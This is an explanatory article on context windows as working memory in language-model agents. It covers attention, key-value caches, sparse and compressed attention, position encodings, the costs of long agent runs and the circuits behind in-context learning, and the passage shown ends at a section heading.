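# Context Windows as Working Memory in Language-Model Agents: Limits, In-Context Learning and the Use of Distant Information

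## What a context window is and how it resembles working memory

A context window is the largest number of tokens that a language model can take in and produce in one call. Tokens are the units of text a model reads and writes, mostly short words and pieces of longer ones; an English token averages about three quarters of a word. The tokens in the window at a given moment are the context, which may include a user's question, the earlier part of a conversation, whole documents and the answer the model has written so far. A typical window held about two thousand tokens in 2020, and the leading models now accept about a million.

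The size of the window matters most for agents. A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly calls a model, carries out the actions the model writes, and sends back the results, so that the model can complete a task of many steps. An agent fixing a bug in a large program may run for hours, and something it finds in the first hour can affect a step in the third only if that information is still in the window or has been put back there. Psychologists use the term working memory for a limited store that holds and processes information for the task at hand, and people who build or write about language models have borrowed it for the context window. The comparison is useful up to a point, and seeing where it fails requires some knowledge of what a model does with the text it receives.

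### Tokens, weights and the forward pass

A language model is a very large formula. Its constants are the weights, billions of numbers that training sets and that don't change while the model is in use. Software cuts the text into tokens and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers from a table that is part of the weights. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The model uses the last token's final vector to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. One run through these steps is called a forward pass. The software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 passes.

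The model keeps a running vector for each token, called the token's residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds to it the outputs of the layer's attention heads and feed-forward network. The feed-forward network works on each token separately. Only attention heads carry information from one token to another, so any effect that a sentence on page 3 of a document has on the answer must pass through them.

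Processing a context and generating text do not change a model's weights, so the model keeps nothing when a call ends. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) calls language models "stateless" for this reason. A chat assistant seems to remember the start of a conversation because the application sends the whole conversation again with each new message. Companies that run models often store intermediate results for the repeated part, which reduces the computation needed for the next call without changing its result. Apart from randomness in sampling tokens, a model's output depends only on its weights and the context.

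### How attention reads the window

An attention head uses three small matrices, all part of the weights, to turn a token's residual stream into three shorter vectors. The query, q, stands for what the current token needs. The key, k, stands for what a token offers to others, and the value, v, holds the content that the head will copy if it selects that token. For the current token, the head compares its query with the key of every token up to and including itself:

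attention weights = softmax(q·k / √d)

output = sum over all tokens of (attention weight × v)

Here q·k is the dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way, and d is the number of entries in each. Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a reasonable range. If the entries were independent random numbers with variance 1, the dot product would have variance d, so vectors with many entries would produce extreme scores. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the results are all positive and add up to one. With three tokens whose scores are 2, 1 and 0, the attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Unlike the model's fixed weights, these are computed afresh for each text. The head then adds its output to the current token's residual stream. A layer has many heads running in parallel, each with its own matrices.

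Attention weights must add up to one, so a larger share for one token leaves less for the others. Suppose the one relevant token scores 5 points above all the others. It receives 60 percent of the attention among 100 tokens but only 1.5 percent among 10,000, where the head's output is mostly an average of irrelevant material. However, the lead needed to keep its 60 percent share grows only with the logarithm of the length, to about 14 points in a million tokens, so a well-trained head could in principle pick out one token in a million. To do this, it needs a key that separates the right token very sharply from everything else, which is harder when the window contains many similar things.

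The same constraint produces an effect called an attention sink. Many heads perform a narrow function, such as linking a pronoun to a name, that doesn't apply at most positions in a text. At those positions, a head still cannot give every token a weight of zero. If it scores all tokens equally low, softmax returns equal weights, and the head adds an average of the whole context to the residual stream. During training, the head instead learns to give a very high score to one token whose value vector is close to zero, so its output is also close to zero. A token that scores 10 points above each of 999 others receives 96 percent of the attention. This is usually the first token in the text, since every later token can attend to it. High attention on a token is therefore weak evidence that its content matters.

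### An agent's context over three steps

In this example, an agent has to find out why a test in a software project fails, then fix the fault. The program around the model, called the harness, runs the tools and controls what enters the context. The token counts below are invented but realistic.

| Call | What the harness sends | Tokens sent | What the model writes | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
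| 1 | Standing instructions and tool descriptions (3,000), the user's request (50) | 3,050 | A command that runs the tests | 40 |
| 2 | Everything so far, plus the output of the tests (2,000) | 5,090 | A command that opens a source file | 30 |
| 3 | Everything so far, plus the file (6,000) | 11,120 | The corrected lines and a short report | 300 |

By the end, the context has grown from 3,050 tokens to 11,420, mostly because of tool results. The model has read the standing instructions three times, and its total input is 19,260 tokens. This re-reading is a large part of what long runs cost. If the harness had left the test output out of the third call, the model would have had a file to correct but no error message, even though it had requested that output one call earlier.

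Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) formalize this loop in their survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*. At step t the agent's action is a_t = π(o_t, m_t, Q), where Q is the fixed task, o_t is the agent's observation of the environment and of whatever earlier history it can see, and m_t is material fetched from a memory system. The action then changes the environment, which produces the next observation. In the example, Q is the user's request, o_t contains the tool results, and m_t is empty because the agent has no separate memory. Information from an earlier step can affect the action only through o_t or m_t, and in an ordinary agent both reach the model as text in the window.

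### Window sizes in December 2026

Windows of about a million tokens are standard among the leading American models. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1 million tokens for Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, and for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, but 200,000 for the older and cheaper Haiku 4.5. For paid chat plans, Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* also gives 1 million for the newer Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and 500,000 for several older models. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, shared between at most 922,000 tokens of input and 128,000 of output. TrustList's software directory entry *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026) lists the same figures for the successor, which OpenAI released on November 17.

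A million tokens is the length of ten copies of the first Harry Potter book, according to Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference*. In February 2024, Willison (2024) noted that Google's Gemini 1.5 would reach the public with a context window of 128,000 tokens, while a limited group could try a version with 1 million and Google's researchers had promising results at 10 million. Almost three years later, a million-token window is a normal product feature, and the largest companies' main models have not moved beyond it.

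Smaller companies have announced larger windows. On December 2, Subquadratic released a model with a 4-million-token window (Subquadratic, *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model*, 2026). The model selects, based on content, which positions each token attends to, so it does not compare every token with every other. Mirendil (2026), a start-up that builds tools for AI research, says its model Fern holds up to 10 million tokens, which it describes as enough for days of an agent's work. On November 13, EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (2026) still listed access to Fern as coming soon. Refiant, another start-up, launched a 10-million-token model called Protea in July.

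All of these figures are the makers' limits on how much text a model accepts. They do not measure how much of that text the model can use.

### Working memory in people

The psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch introduced the modern idea of working memory in 1974. Earlier models had a short-term store that held information before it passed to long-term memory. Baddeley and Hitch asked volunteers to reason about simple sentences while remembering a string of digits. The volunteers slowed down but still got most of the answers right, whereas a full load of digits should have ruined their reasoning if both tasks relied on the same small store. Baddeley and Hitch concluded that working memory has one store for speech sounds, another for visual and spatial material, and a central executive that directs attention and processes information. Baddeley later added a buffer that combines material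 from different sources into single episodes.

Working memory's stores are small and need constant maintenance. The one for speech sounds loses its contents within about two seconds unless a person silently repeats them, as people do with a phone number before dialing. In a 2001 review, Nelson Cowan estimated the central capacity at about four chunks when people cannot rehearse or regroup the items. A chunk is a set of items already stored as a unit in long-term memory. The letters F, B and I make one chunk for most Americans but three for someone who has never heard of the agency.

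### Three accounts of working memory in agents

The simplest account equates the context window with working memory. Journalists tend to write this way. For example, SiliconANGLE's *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model* (2026) explains that windows determine how much a model can hold "in working memory at once." The comparison also has a research tradition behind it. Sumers and colleagues point out that early methods that had models write out their reasoning step by step already used the model's context as a form of working memory.

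Sumers and colleagues, a group at Princeton, propose a broader view based on older AI research into cognitive architectures, which are programs organized after a theory of the mind. Their main example, Soar, keeps its rules in long-term memory and its current perceptions, goals and intermediate results in working memory. On each cycle, it compares its rules' conditions with the contents of working memory and applies the best match, which changes those contents. Sumers and colleagues see a language model as a similar system, but a probabilistic one. Given a prompt X, it produces X followed by a continuation Y, with a probability for each possible Y. The weights act as the rules, and the prompt is the string they apply to.

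Sumers and colleagues define an agent's working memory as a data structure that persists from one call to the next. It holds recent observations, active goals and knowledge that the agent has fetched or worked out. For each call, the harness selects part of this memory and inserts it into a template to make the prompt. The harness then splits the model's output into named pieces, such as an action and its arguments, and stores them in working memory. In each decision cycle, the agent proposes actions, evaluates them if there are several, and carries out one. Long-term memory is outside this loop and comes in three kinds: records of past episodes, facts about the world, and procedures, which include both the model's weights and the agent's own code.

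The two accounts give different answers in a variation on the earlier example. Suppose the harness keeps the 6,000-token source file in a variable and sends the model only the 200 tokens around the error. For Sumers and colleagues, the whole file is in the agent's working memory, while on the simple account only the excerpt is. Both are accurate, but they describe different things. Only the excerpt of the file can affect the model's next token, but the agent as a system can draw on the whole file for its next prompt. The broader definition suits people who design harnesses because it covers what they design. However, it leaves out the tight limit that made working memory interesting to psychologists, since a variable can be as large as the computer's memory allows. That limit applies only when the harness builds the prompt.

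In their survey, Hu and colleagues focus on how agents manage memory rather than where information sits. They describe a single memory state and three operations on it: formation turns new results into candidates for storage, evolution merges them with existing memory or discards what has little use, and retrieval fetches material for the next action. Whether memory counts as short-term or long-term depends on when an agent performs these operations, and they describe working memory as managing the workspace within a single task. The simplest form of formation just adds each new observation to the store, as happens to the context in the table above. On this view, an unmanaged context window is the most basic kind of working memory, and stores that agents actively rewrite are at the other end of the range. The emphasis on management fits the agents of 2026 well, since their harnesses summarize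 and prune. It is less helpful for determining whether a model can use a given fact at a given step, because that depends on whether the fact is in the window.

The context window is the model's working memory, but only part of the agent's.

### How far the comparison goes

Like human working memory, the context window is limited and holds the material the model is working on. A model can use a fact in its context without searching for it, and the text of its reasoning goes into the same window as the material it reasons about. The contents are also lost at the end of a task unless something saves them. In Reflexion, a 2023 system that Sumers and colleagues describe, the model writes down a lesson when the agent fails a task, for example that the kitchen has no dishwasher, and the harness puts that note into the context when the agent tries again.

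One difference is that people tend to remember the gist of a passage and lose its wording within seconds, while a context holds every token exactly. A model can therefore reproduce a long serial number from 50 pages back without having grouped its characters or understood it. But an attention head retrieves a weighted blend of information from the context, and that blend can be wrong even when the stored text is perfect.

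The most obvious difference is capacity. Nobody knows how many chunks a million tokens make for a model, but the number is far above the four or so that human working memory holds, even though models have limits of their own when many similar items compete. Models now rarely lose the start of a long document because they run out of room, as a literal reading of the analogy would suggest. When a model with a million-token window overlooks something on the second page of a report, the text is still in the window, and the failure lies in how the attention heads selected from it.

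Unlike the contents of working memory, the contents of a context window do not fade and need no rehearsal. They also remain after they stop being useful. A person who has fixed a bug soon stops thinking about the old error message. In an agent's context, the failed test output remains word for word along with the output of the test that passed, and the attention heads score both at every later step until the harness removes one of them.

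## How the window is stored, and what limits its size

The computer stores keys and values for each token as long as the token stays in the context. These take up most of the space, since a million tokens of English text fill only a few megabytes. Memory therefore limits the length of the window, as does the time needed to search all the keys. A model also fails on texts much longer than the ones in its training data.

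### The key-value cache

Every new token needs a forward pass, and without a key-value cache, a program would run the whole context through the model each time. In the third call of the earlier example, the agent's model read 11,120 tokens and wrote 300, which would mean processing about 3.4 million tokens. With the cache, it processes about 11,400.

The model first processes the entire input in one stage, called prefill, and the software saves every layer's keys and values in graphics processor (GPU) memory. To produce the next token, the model computes a query, key and value for the newest token only, and its heads compare that query with the saved keys. The software then adds the new key and value to the store. The saved entries never need updating, because tokens attend only backward, so later tokens cannot change their keys or values.

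The size of the cache follows from the design of the model:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 is there because each head stores a key and a value. In a model with 60 layers, 8 key-value heads, 128 numbers per vector and 2 bytes per number, each token takes 2 × 60 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 245,760 bytes, or about 246 KB, though a token is typically only four letters long. A million tokens take about 246 GB. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 GB of memory, so the cache for a conversation that long would fill more than three of them, not counting the model's weights.

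### Why long inputs take so much computation

During prefill, a head compares each token's query with that token's own key and all earlier keys. This takes n(n+1)/2 comparisons for n tokens, or roughly half of n squared, which is about 500,000 per head for 1,000 tokens and about 500 billion for a million. Doubling the length quadruples the work of attention but only doubles that of the feed-forward network, so attention accounts for most of the computation at great lengths.

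In *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*, Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues found that one layer of this full, or "dense", attention took 54 seconds to process a million tokens on an H100 GPU, and a large model has dozens of layers. Their test used FlashAttention-2, a version of the standard fast implementation of dense attention. FlashAttention saves memory by computing the table of scores in blocks, so the GPU never holds the whole table. It produces the same results with the same number of operations, so the computation still grows quadratically with the number of tokens.

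After prefill, computation grows more slowly. The model compares each new token's query once with every stored key, so the computation per token rises in proportion to the length of the context.

### Smaller caches and fewer comparisons

In older models, every query head had its own keys and values. With 64 such heads, the example model would need almost 2 MB per token. Grouped-query attention lets several query heads share one set of keys and values, so 64 query heads can use just 8 sets. Each head in a group still has its own queries, but compares them with the same keys as the rest of the group. Latent attention, which *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) traces to DeepSeek's V2 model, stores one compressed vector per token in each layer instead of separate keys and values for the heads. If that vector had 512 numbers, the example model would need 61 KB per token instead of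 246 KB.

Both methods save memory but do not reduce the number of comparisons. Ramirez and colleagues say that latent attention reduces the memory needed to store a long context, not the computation needed to read one in. Reducing that computation means skipping comparisons. The simplest way is a sliding window, in which each token attends only to, say, the 128 tokens before it. The computation then grows in proportion to the length of the text, but a layer with such a window cannot use anything further back, however relevant it is.

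State-space models such as Mamba go further and replace the cache with a state of fixed size, which the model updates at every token. Memory use stays constant, but a fixed state can't preserve an unlimited amount of text, and these models are weak at reproducing earlier passages exactly. Developers who use them in products usually add some dense attention layers to restore that ability, which brings back computation that grows quadratically with the length of the text.

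With learned sparse attention, each token attends to only a small part of the context, which the model selects by content from anywhere in the window. DeepSeek and Subquadratic use different forms of it.

### What DeepSeek-V4 compresses

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by DeepSeek, describes two models with million-token windows, V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash. Nearly all their layers alternate between two kinds of attention.

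In a layer with compressed sparse attention, the model first merges every 4 tokens into one cache entry, so a million tokens become 250,000 entries. Each entry is a weighted average, with weights the model computes from the tokens themselves, and also draws on the previous 4 tokens. A small scoring component, the indexer, then rates every entry against the current token's query, using short vectors and low-precision arithmetic. The model runs ordinary attention on only the highest-rated entries, 512 in V4-Flash and 1,024 in V4-Pro. In V4-Flash, those entries cover about 2,000 tokens, or 0.2 percent of a full window.

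In a layer with heavily compressed attention, the model merges every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all of these entries, which number fewer than 8,000 for a full window. In both kinds of layer, the model also attends to the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. DeepSeek also added a learned constant to the total that the scores are divided by in the softmax step. A head's attention weights can then add up to less than one, so when no token is relevant to a head, it no longer needs one of them as an attention sink.

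DeepSeek estimates that at a million tokens, the resulting cache is about 2 percent of the size of a standard one with 8 key-value heads, 128 numbers per vector and 2 bytes per number. The 246 GB example uses those settings, so its cache would shrink to about 5 GB.

This saving comes with a loss of detail. The harness still has every token, but for anything more than 128 tokens back, the attention heads in these layers read a blend of 4 or 128 tokens. If the blend has lost a digit of a serial number, a head can't recover it there even if it selects the right entry. DeepSeek's evidence suggests that the loss is small in practice. Before any fine-tuning, V4-Flash scored 44.7 on LongBench-V2, a test of questions about long documents, against 40.2 for the larger and less compressed V3.2. However, DeepSeek also improved the training data between the two models, so the comparison does not isolate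 the effect of compression.

Compression also makes the cache harder to manage. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) examines speculative decoding, in which the software drafts several possible continuations and the model keeps the one that matches its own predictions. With an ordinary cache, the software can delete a rejected draft's entries one token at a time. In DeepSeek-V4, an entry may mix accepted and rejected tokens, so it is valid only for the exact text that produced it.

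DeepSeek's next model, V4.1-Flash, needs 890 bytes per token for its long-range cache. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives enough detail to reconstruct the number. Groups of layers share one cache, so the whole model stores 2.5 entries per token. Each entry has 512 numbers at half a byte each, plus 32 bytes of scaling factors, which makes 288 bytes. The indexer's key adds 68 bytes, for a total of 356 bytes per entry, or 890 per token. The cache for a million tokens therefore fits in less than a gigabyte. DeepSeek calculates that its first model needed 437 times as much per token, or almost 390 KB.

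V4.1-Flash gives up more than its predecessor to achieve this. In the second half of the network, one layer scans the whole context and picks a pool of up to 16,384 positions, and every later layer selects from that pool. If the scan misses a passage, the long-range attention of the later layers can't reach it. DeepSeek also stopped keeping the short-range cache on disk. When that cache is missing, the software rebuilds it approximately from the last 128 tokens of the stored text. Unlike with an ordinary cache, the model's result can therefore depend slightly on where the stored part of the context ended. DeepSeek reports that this has a negligible effect on answer quality.

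### What Subquadratic's selection gives up

Each comparison by DeepSeek's indexer takes little computation, but the indexer compares every token with every earlier entry, so its total computation also grows quadratically with the length of the text. Ramirez and colleagues, who work at Subquadratic, calculated how much computation the indexer uses in a model built like DeepSeek-V3.2, where it scores uncompressed tokens. Beyond about 52,000 tokens, the indexer uses more computation than the attention it serves, and at a million tokens it uses 16 times as much. DeepSeek-V4 reduces the indexer's computation by scoring compressed entries, but the amount still quadruples when the text doubles in length.

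Subquadratic's own method, Subquadratic Sparse Attention, selects positions by content, and its computation grows in proportion to input length. Ramirez and colleagues swapped it into an existing open model to make SubQ-1.1-Small. The single layer that took 54 seconds with dense attention took just under one second with their method. For Savant, the newer model with a 4-million-token window, Subquadratic reports a typical wait for the first token of 10 seconds with a million-token input and 45 seconds with 4 million. The wait is about 4.4 times as long for four times the text, whereas quadratic growth would make it 16 times as long.

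The selection mechanism is not public (Ramirez and colleagues call it "outside the scope of this report"), so other researchers can't check what kinds of information it tends to miss. At 12 million tokens, SubQ-1.1-Small attends to 0.13 percent of token pairs, and a layer cannot use a token that its selection step has skipped. Savant also trails Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 on several general tests, including graduate-level science questions (92.4 against 95.6) and software engineering (66.4 against 71.0). The two models differ in many ways besides attention, so these gaps are weak evidence about the attention method.

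The experience of MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, is better evidence that reducing the computation used for attention can make a model worse at some tasks. Its M1 model mixed full attention with a form that needs less computation, but for M2, in 2025, the company went back to full attention in every layer. According to Ramirez and colleagues, mixed versions had matched full attention on standard benchmarks but did worse on questions that chain several facts together, an ability those benchmarks don't measure.

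### Rotary position encoding

A long window also requires a model to represent each token's position. The attention formula alone ignores distance, because the dot product of a query and a key is the same whether the key's token is 5 positions back or 5,000. Most current models add position information with rotary position encoding (RoPE), which Jianlin Su and colleagues introduced in 2021.

RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates it around the origin. The angle is the token's position multiplied by a speed that differs from pair to pair:

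angle of pair i at position p = p × 10,000^(−2i/d)

Here d is the number of entries in the vector, and i runs from 0 to d/2 − 1. With 128 entries there are 64 pairs. The fastest pair turns by one radian, or 57 degrees, per token and completes a circle about every six tokens. The slowest pair needs about 54,000 tokens for one circle. Rotating a query and a key by the same angle leaves their dot product unchanged, so the score depends only on the difference between their angles, which reflects the distance between the two tokens. The fast pairs distinguish neighboring words, and the slow pairs distinguish words as far apart as the start and end of a chapter.

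Suppose that no text in a model's training data was longer than 4,096 tokens. The slowest pair then never turned more than 27 degrees between any two tokens, but in a text of 32,768 tokens it can turn 217 degrees. Training has adjusted the weights to produce useful scores only for angles up to 27 degrees. Several of the slower pairs have the same problem, so scores become unreliable and the model's output can turn into nonsense soon after the text exceeds 4,096 tokens.

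Position interpolation, which researchers at Meta published in 2023, squeezes the new positions into the old range. To stretch a window from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, it divides every position by 8, so token 32,000 gets the angles that token 4,000 had before. No pair then turns further than it did in training. But neighboring tokens now differ by 7 degrees in the fastest pair instead of 57, which makes it harder for the model to tell the order of adjacent words.

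YaRN, which Bowen Peng and colleagues published later that year, avoids most of this loss by slowing some pairs less than others. In the standard settings, a pair that made more than 32 full turns within the old window keeps its speed, because the model has already seen it at every angle. A pair that made less than one turn slows down by the full factor of 8, and pairs in between slow down by a smaller factor. In the example, 21 pairs keep their speed, 18 slow down fully and 25 fall in between. YaRN also multiplies the attention scores by a constant, about 1.46 for an eightfold stretch, which helps the best match stand out among more competing tokens.

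### Why long training texts are needed too

Interpolation gives distant tokens angles that the model can handle, but it doesn't train any attention head to fetch information from 500,000 tokens away. Training develops that ability only when a distant passage helps the model predict the next token, which requires long, connected texts such as books or large code bases. A thousand recipes joined end to end are long enough, but the first recipe does little to help predict the last.

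Ramirez and colleagues combined the two steps to build SubQ-1.1-Small. They began with a model that had a window of 262,000 tokens and used YaRN to extend it to 512,000, then 1 million, then 2 million. Between extensions, they trained the model on books, long documents and whole code repositories. Across more than a hundred experiments, the amount of this training predicted the ability to find distant information more consistently than anything else they varied, and later fine-tuning did not make up for a lack of it. They did not repeat the process on models with other kinds of attention, where the amount of this training may matter less. In some early versions, the long training improved retrieval but lowered scores on knowledge tests, and the team had to add further training to recover the lost skills.

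DeepSeek also lengthens its training texts in stages, since short sequences take less compute. V4's training sequences grew from 4,000 tokens to 16,000, 64,000 and then a million. V4.1-Flash trained on sequences of 64,000 tokens for the first 34 trillion tokens and of up to a million for the remaining 11 trillion. When short documents are packed into one long sequence, DeepSeek prevents the model from attending across the boundaries between them, while Ramirez and colleagues let it attend to the whole sequence.

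### What a long run costs

Providers save the key-value cache between calls to make an agent's re-reading cheaper. According to OpenAI's guide to prompt caching, if a new request begins with exactly the same tokens as an earlier one, the model can reuse the stored keys and values for those tokens and process only the rest. For GPT-6.2 Astra, writing tokens to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading them back costs 0.05 times that price.

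If an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and files and adds 5,000 tokens per step, counting both its own output and the tool results, its fiftieth call has 265,000 tokens of input. Together, the 50 calls send 50 × 20,000 + 5,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 49) = 7,125,000 tokens, although only 265,000 of them are new. At GPT-6.2 Astra's uncached price of $8 per million input tokens, the input costs $57. With caching, the agent writes 265,000 tokens to the cache at $10 per million, which costs $2.65, and reads 6.86 million from it at $0.40 per million, which costs $2.74. The total is $5.39, plus the price of the output.

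OpenAI's page for the earlier GPT-6 Astra lists a surcharge on requests with more than 272,000 input tokens. OpenAI bills the whole request at double the input and cache rates and 1.5 times the output rate. Its price list shows the same doubling of input prices for the smaller GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna. If GPT-6.2 Astra has the same surcharge, the fiftieth call is just under the threshold, and the agent reaches the surcharge at step 52. The table shows the input cost of stopping at 50 steps and of going on to 100.

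| Steps | Largest call (tokens) | Total input (tokens) | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 265,000 | 7.1 million | $57 | $5.39 |
| 100 | 515,000 | 26.8 million | $369 | $25.74 |

Doubling the number of steps raises the cost almost fivefold, even with caching, because the total input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps and the surcharge adds to the cost.

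The discount depends on keeping the start of the context unchanged. If a harness changes a single word of the standing instructions before the fiftieth call, such as a time stamp, nothing after that word matches the stored version. Writing the whole context to the cache again costs $2.65, while the call would otherwise have cost 15 cents. Summarizing old steps has the same effect on everything after the first change. A long pause can also be expensive, because OpenAI guarantees the discounted rate for only 30 minutes after the last use unless the developer pays 2.5 times the input price for a 12-hour guarantee.

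Smaller caches, sparse attention and stretched position encodings determine how much text fits in a window and how much memory and computation it takes to keep it there. Fitting a sentence in the window does not guarantee that the model will use it.

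## How a model learns from examples without changing its weights

A short prompt can give a model a task that its training could not have prepared it for:

```
The train left an hour late -> bar
Our garden is full of roses -> foo
The hotel lost my booking -> bar
She laughed all through dinner -> foo
The bread was stale ->
```

A capable model continues with "bar". Programmers use foo and bar as placeholder names, so the model has seen both words many times, but nothing in its weights links foo to pleasant sentences and bar to unpleasant ones. Another prompt could reverse the pairing. The model has to infer the mapping from the four demonstrations and apply it to the fifth sentence within one forward pass, which is a very simple form of in-context learning.

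The attention heads must bring the right label to the final arrow. They can't find it by searching for an earlier copy of "The bread was stale", because the prompt doesn't contain one. From 2022 on, researchers identified several pieces of the mechanism, and in November 2026 Gao and Gao's *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* traced how they fit together for prompts like this one.

### Activation patching

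To find which parts of a model produce an answer, researchers change something inside the model and measure the effect on the output, because attention weights alone cannot show this. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as which label follows a sentence, and save the vectors the model computes. They then rerun one prompt, overwriting a single vector, such as the output of one head at one token, with its counterpart from the other prompt. If the answer moves toward the other prompt's answer, that vector carries part of the difference. In an ablation, they remove a head's output or replace it with its average over many prompts, so that it no longer varies with the text.

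Almost any disturbance changes a network's output a little, so these experiments need controls. The usual control repeats the intervention on the same number of randomly chosen heads. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) adds a control in which the patched vectors come from a prompt with the same rule but different words. Any effect that remains must come from content that does not depend on the particular words.

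Researchers often give the effects in nats, the unit for differences between natural logarithms of probabilities. If a model's preference for bar over foo rises by 1 nat, the odds of bar against foo are multiplied by about 2.7. A rise of 2 nats multiplies the odds by about 7, and a rise of 0.1 nats increases them by about 10 percent.

### Induction heads

The best-known piece is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied at Anthropic. Take the sequence A B C A B, where each letter stands for any token. A person would guess that C comes next, and two attention heads in different layers are enough for a model to do the same:

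1. A head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one just before it and copies that token's identity forward. The residual stream at C now contains the information "the token before me was B".
2. The induction head, in a later layer, forms its query from the current token, the second B. Its keys come from the information that the earlier head copied, so the query matches the key at C. The head copies C's identity to the current position, which raises the probability of C as the next token.

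The rule works for any A, B and C, including combinations that never appeared in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore define an induction head by its behavior on a random sequence of tokens that occurs twice. During the second occurrence, the head must attend to the token that followed the current one in the first occurrence and raise that token's probability.

Their evidence that these heads matter came from following 34 models through training. They measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's loss on the 50th token of a text and on the 500th. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so the difference shows how much the additional context helped. It jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed flat. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the right token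 about 1.5 times the probability at the 500th token that it does at the 50th. Induction heads appeared during the same period, except in one-layer models, which can't contain the two-step circuit and whose in-context learning never improved much.

Because correlation does not establish cause, Olsson and colleagues also intervened on the models. They mixed each token's key with the key of the token before it, which makes the first step unnecessary. One-layer models then improved as well, and deeper ones improved earlier. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the in-context learning. They ran no ablations on their large models, so the evidence there is correlational. They also note that other two-layer mechanisms might form during the same period of training.

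Later work supports a causal role for induction heads in in-context learning. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that suppressing the formation of induction heads during training lowered in-context learning, while encouraging their formation raised it. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) examines the copying step alone and finds that attention with softmax acquires the copying pattern abruptly once there is enough training data, while attention without softmax acquires it gradually. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested eight small open models. In one, removing the strongest induction head lowered the copying score by 1.41, but removing the feed-forward network in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. Attention supplies the copied token, but copying also depends on other parts of the network.

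A model cannot solve the foo and bar prompt by literal copying, because no sentence occurs twice. But Olsson and colleagues found that some induction heads in a 13-billion-parameter model also match by category. In one test text, they labeled pairs of words by category, such as 0 for a month and an animal or 3 for a color and a fruit. When the model had to give the number, one head placed about 65 percent of its attention on earlier lines of the right category, often skipping lines that shared a word but belonged to another category. The researchers could not work out how such a head recognizes the category.

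### Function vectors and task vectors

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for a representation of the task itself inside the model. They gave models demonstrations of simple tasks, such as producing antonyms or naming a country's capital, and averaged each attention head's output at the last token over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers in the demonstrations so that the prompt no longer showed a consistent task, patched in one head's average at a time, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, they selected the 10 heads with the largest effect out of 448. A task's function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs for that task.

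Todd and colleagues then added the vector to the residual stream of a prompt that contained no demonstrations, about a third of the way through the layers. Across six tasks, accuracy rose from 5.5 to 57.5 percent for GPT-J and from 8.2 to 83.8 percent for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. These figures include only questions that the models answered correctly with ten demonstrations, so they show how much of an existing ability the vector restores. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When prompted for a synonym, GPT-J gave the antonym 2.4 percent of the time without the vector and 52.7 percent with it. Adding the vector in the last layers had little effect, which suggests that it triggers computation in later layers rather than containing the answer.

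Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used a simpler procedure. Their prompts listed pairs joined by an arrow, such as a fruit and its color, and ended with a dummy question and an arrow. They saved the residual stream at the last arrow in a middle layer. Then they gave the model only a new question and an arrow, and overwrote the arrow's residual stream with the saved vector. This kept 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy the models had with all the demonstrations, while without the vector the models got 10 to 20 percent right. The vector also tended to override conflicting demonstrations. When the demonstrations asked for the next letter of the alphabet but the vector was for capitalizing, the model capitalized in 77 percent of cases.

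*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found function vectors with similar effects in models newer than those of 2023, specifically Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters.

Function vectors and induction heads explain different things that people call in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found little overlap between induction heads and the heads that build function vectors. Its ablations showed that the function-vector heads drive performance on tasks with a few demonstrations. Olsson and colleagues had measured in-context learning more broadly, as how much easier any text becomes to predict as it goes on. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) tested both measures on models that add layers during training or run the same layers repeatedly. Removing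 function-vector heads hurt performance on tasks with demonstrations more than removing induction heads did. When the researchers removed many heads, removing induction heads hurt the prediction of later tokens more.

A model that can produce "cold" from "hot" learned antonyms in training, so in these studies the vector may only have to select an ability that the weights already hold. That would not explain how a model learns to label unpleasant sentences "bar", because the weights hold no such ability. Hendel and colleagues also say they cannot explain how a model forms or uses the vector.

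### A memory at the label tokens

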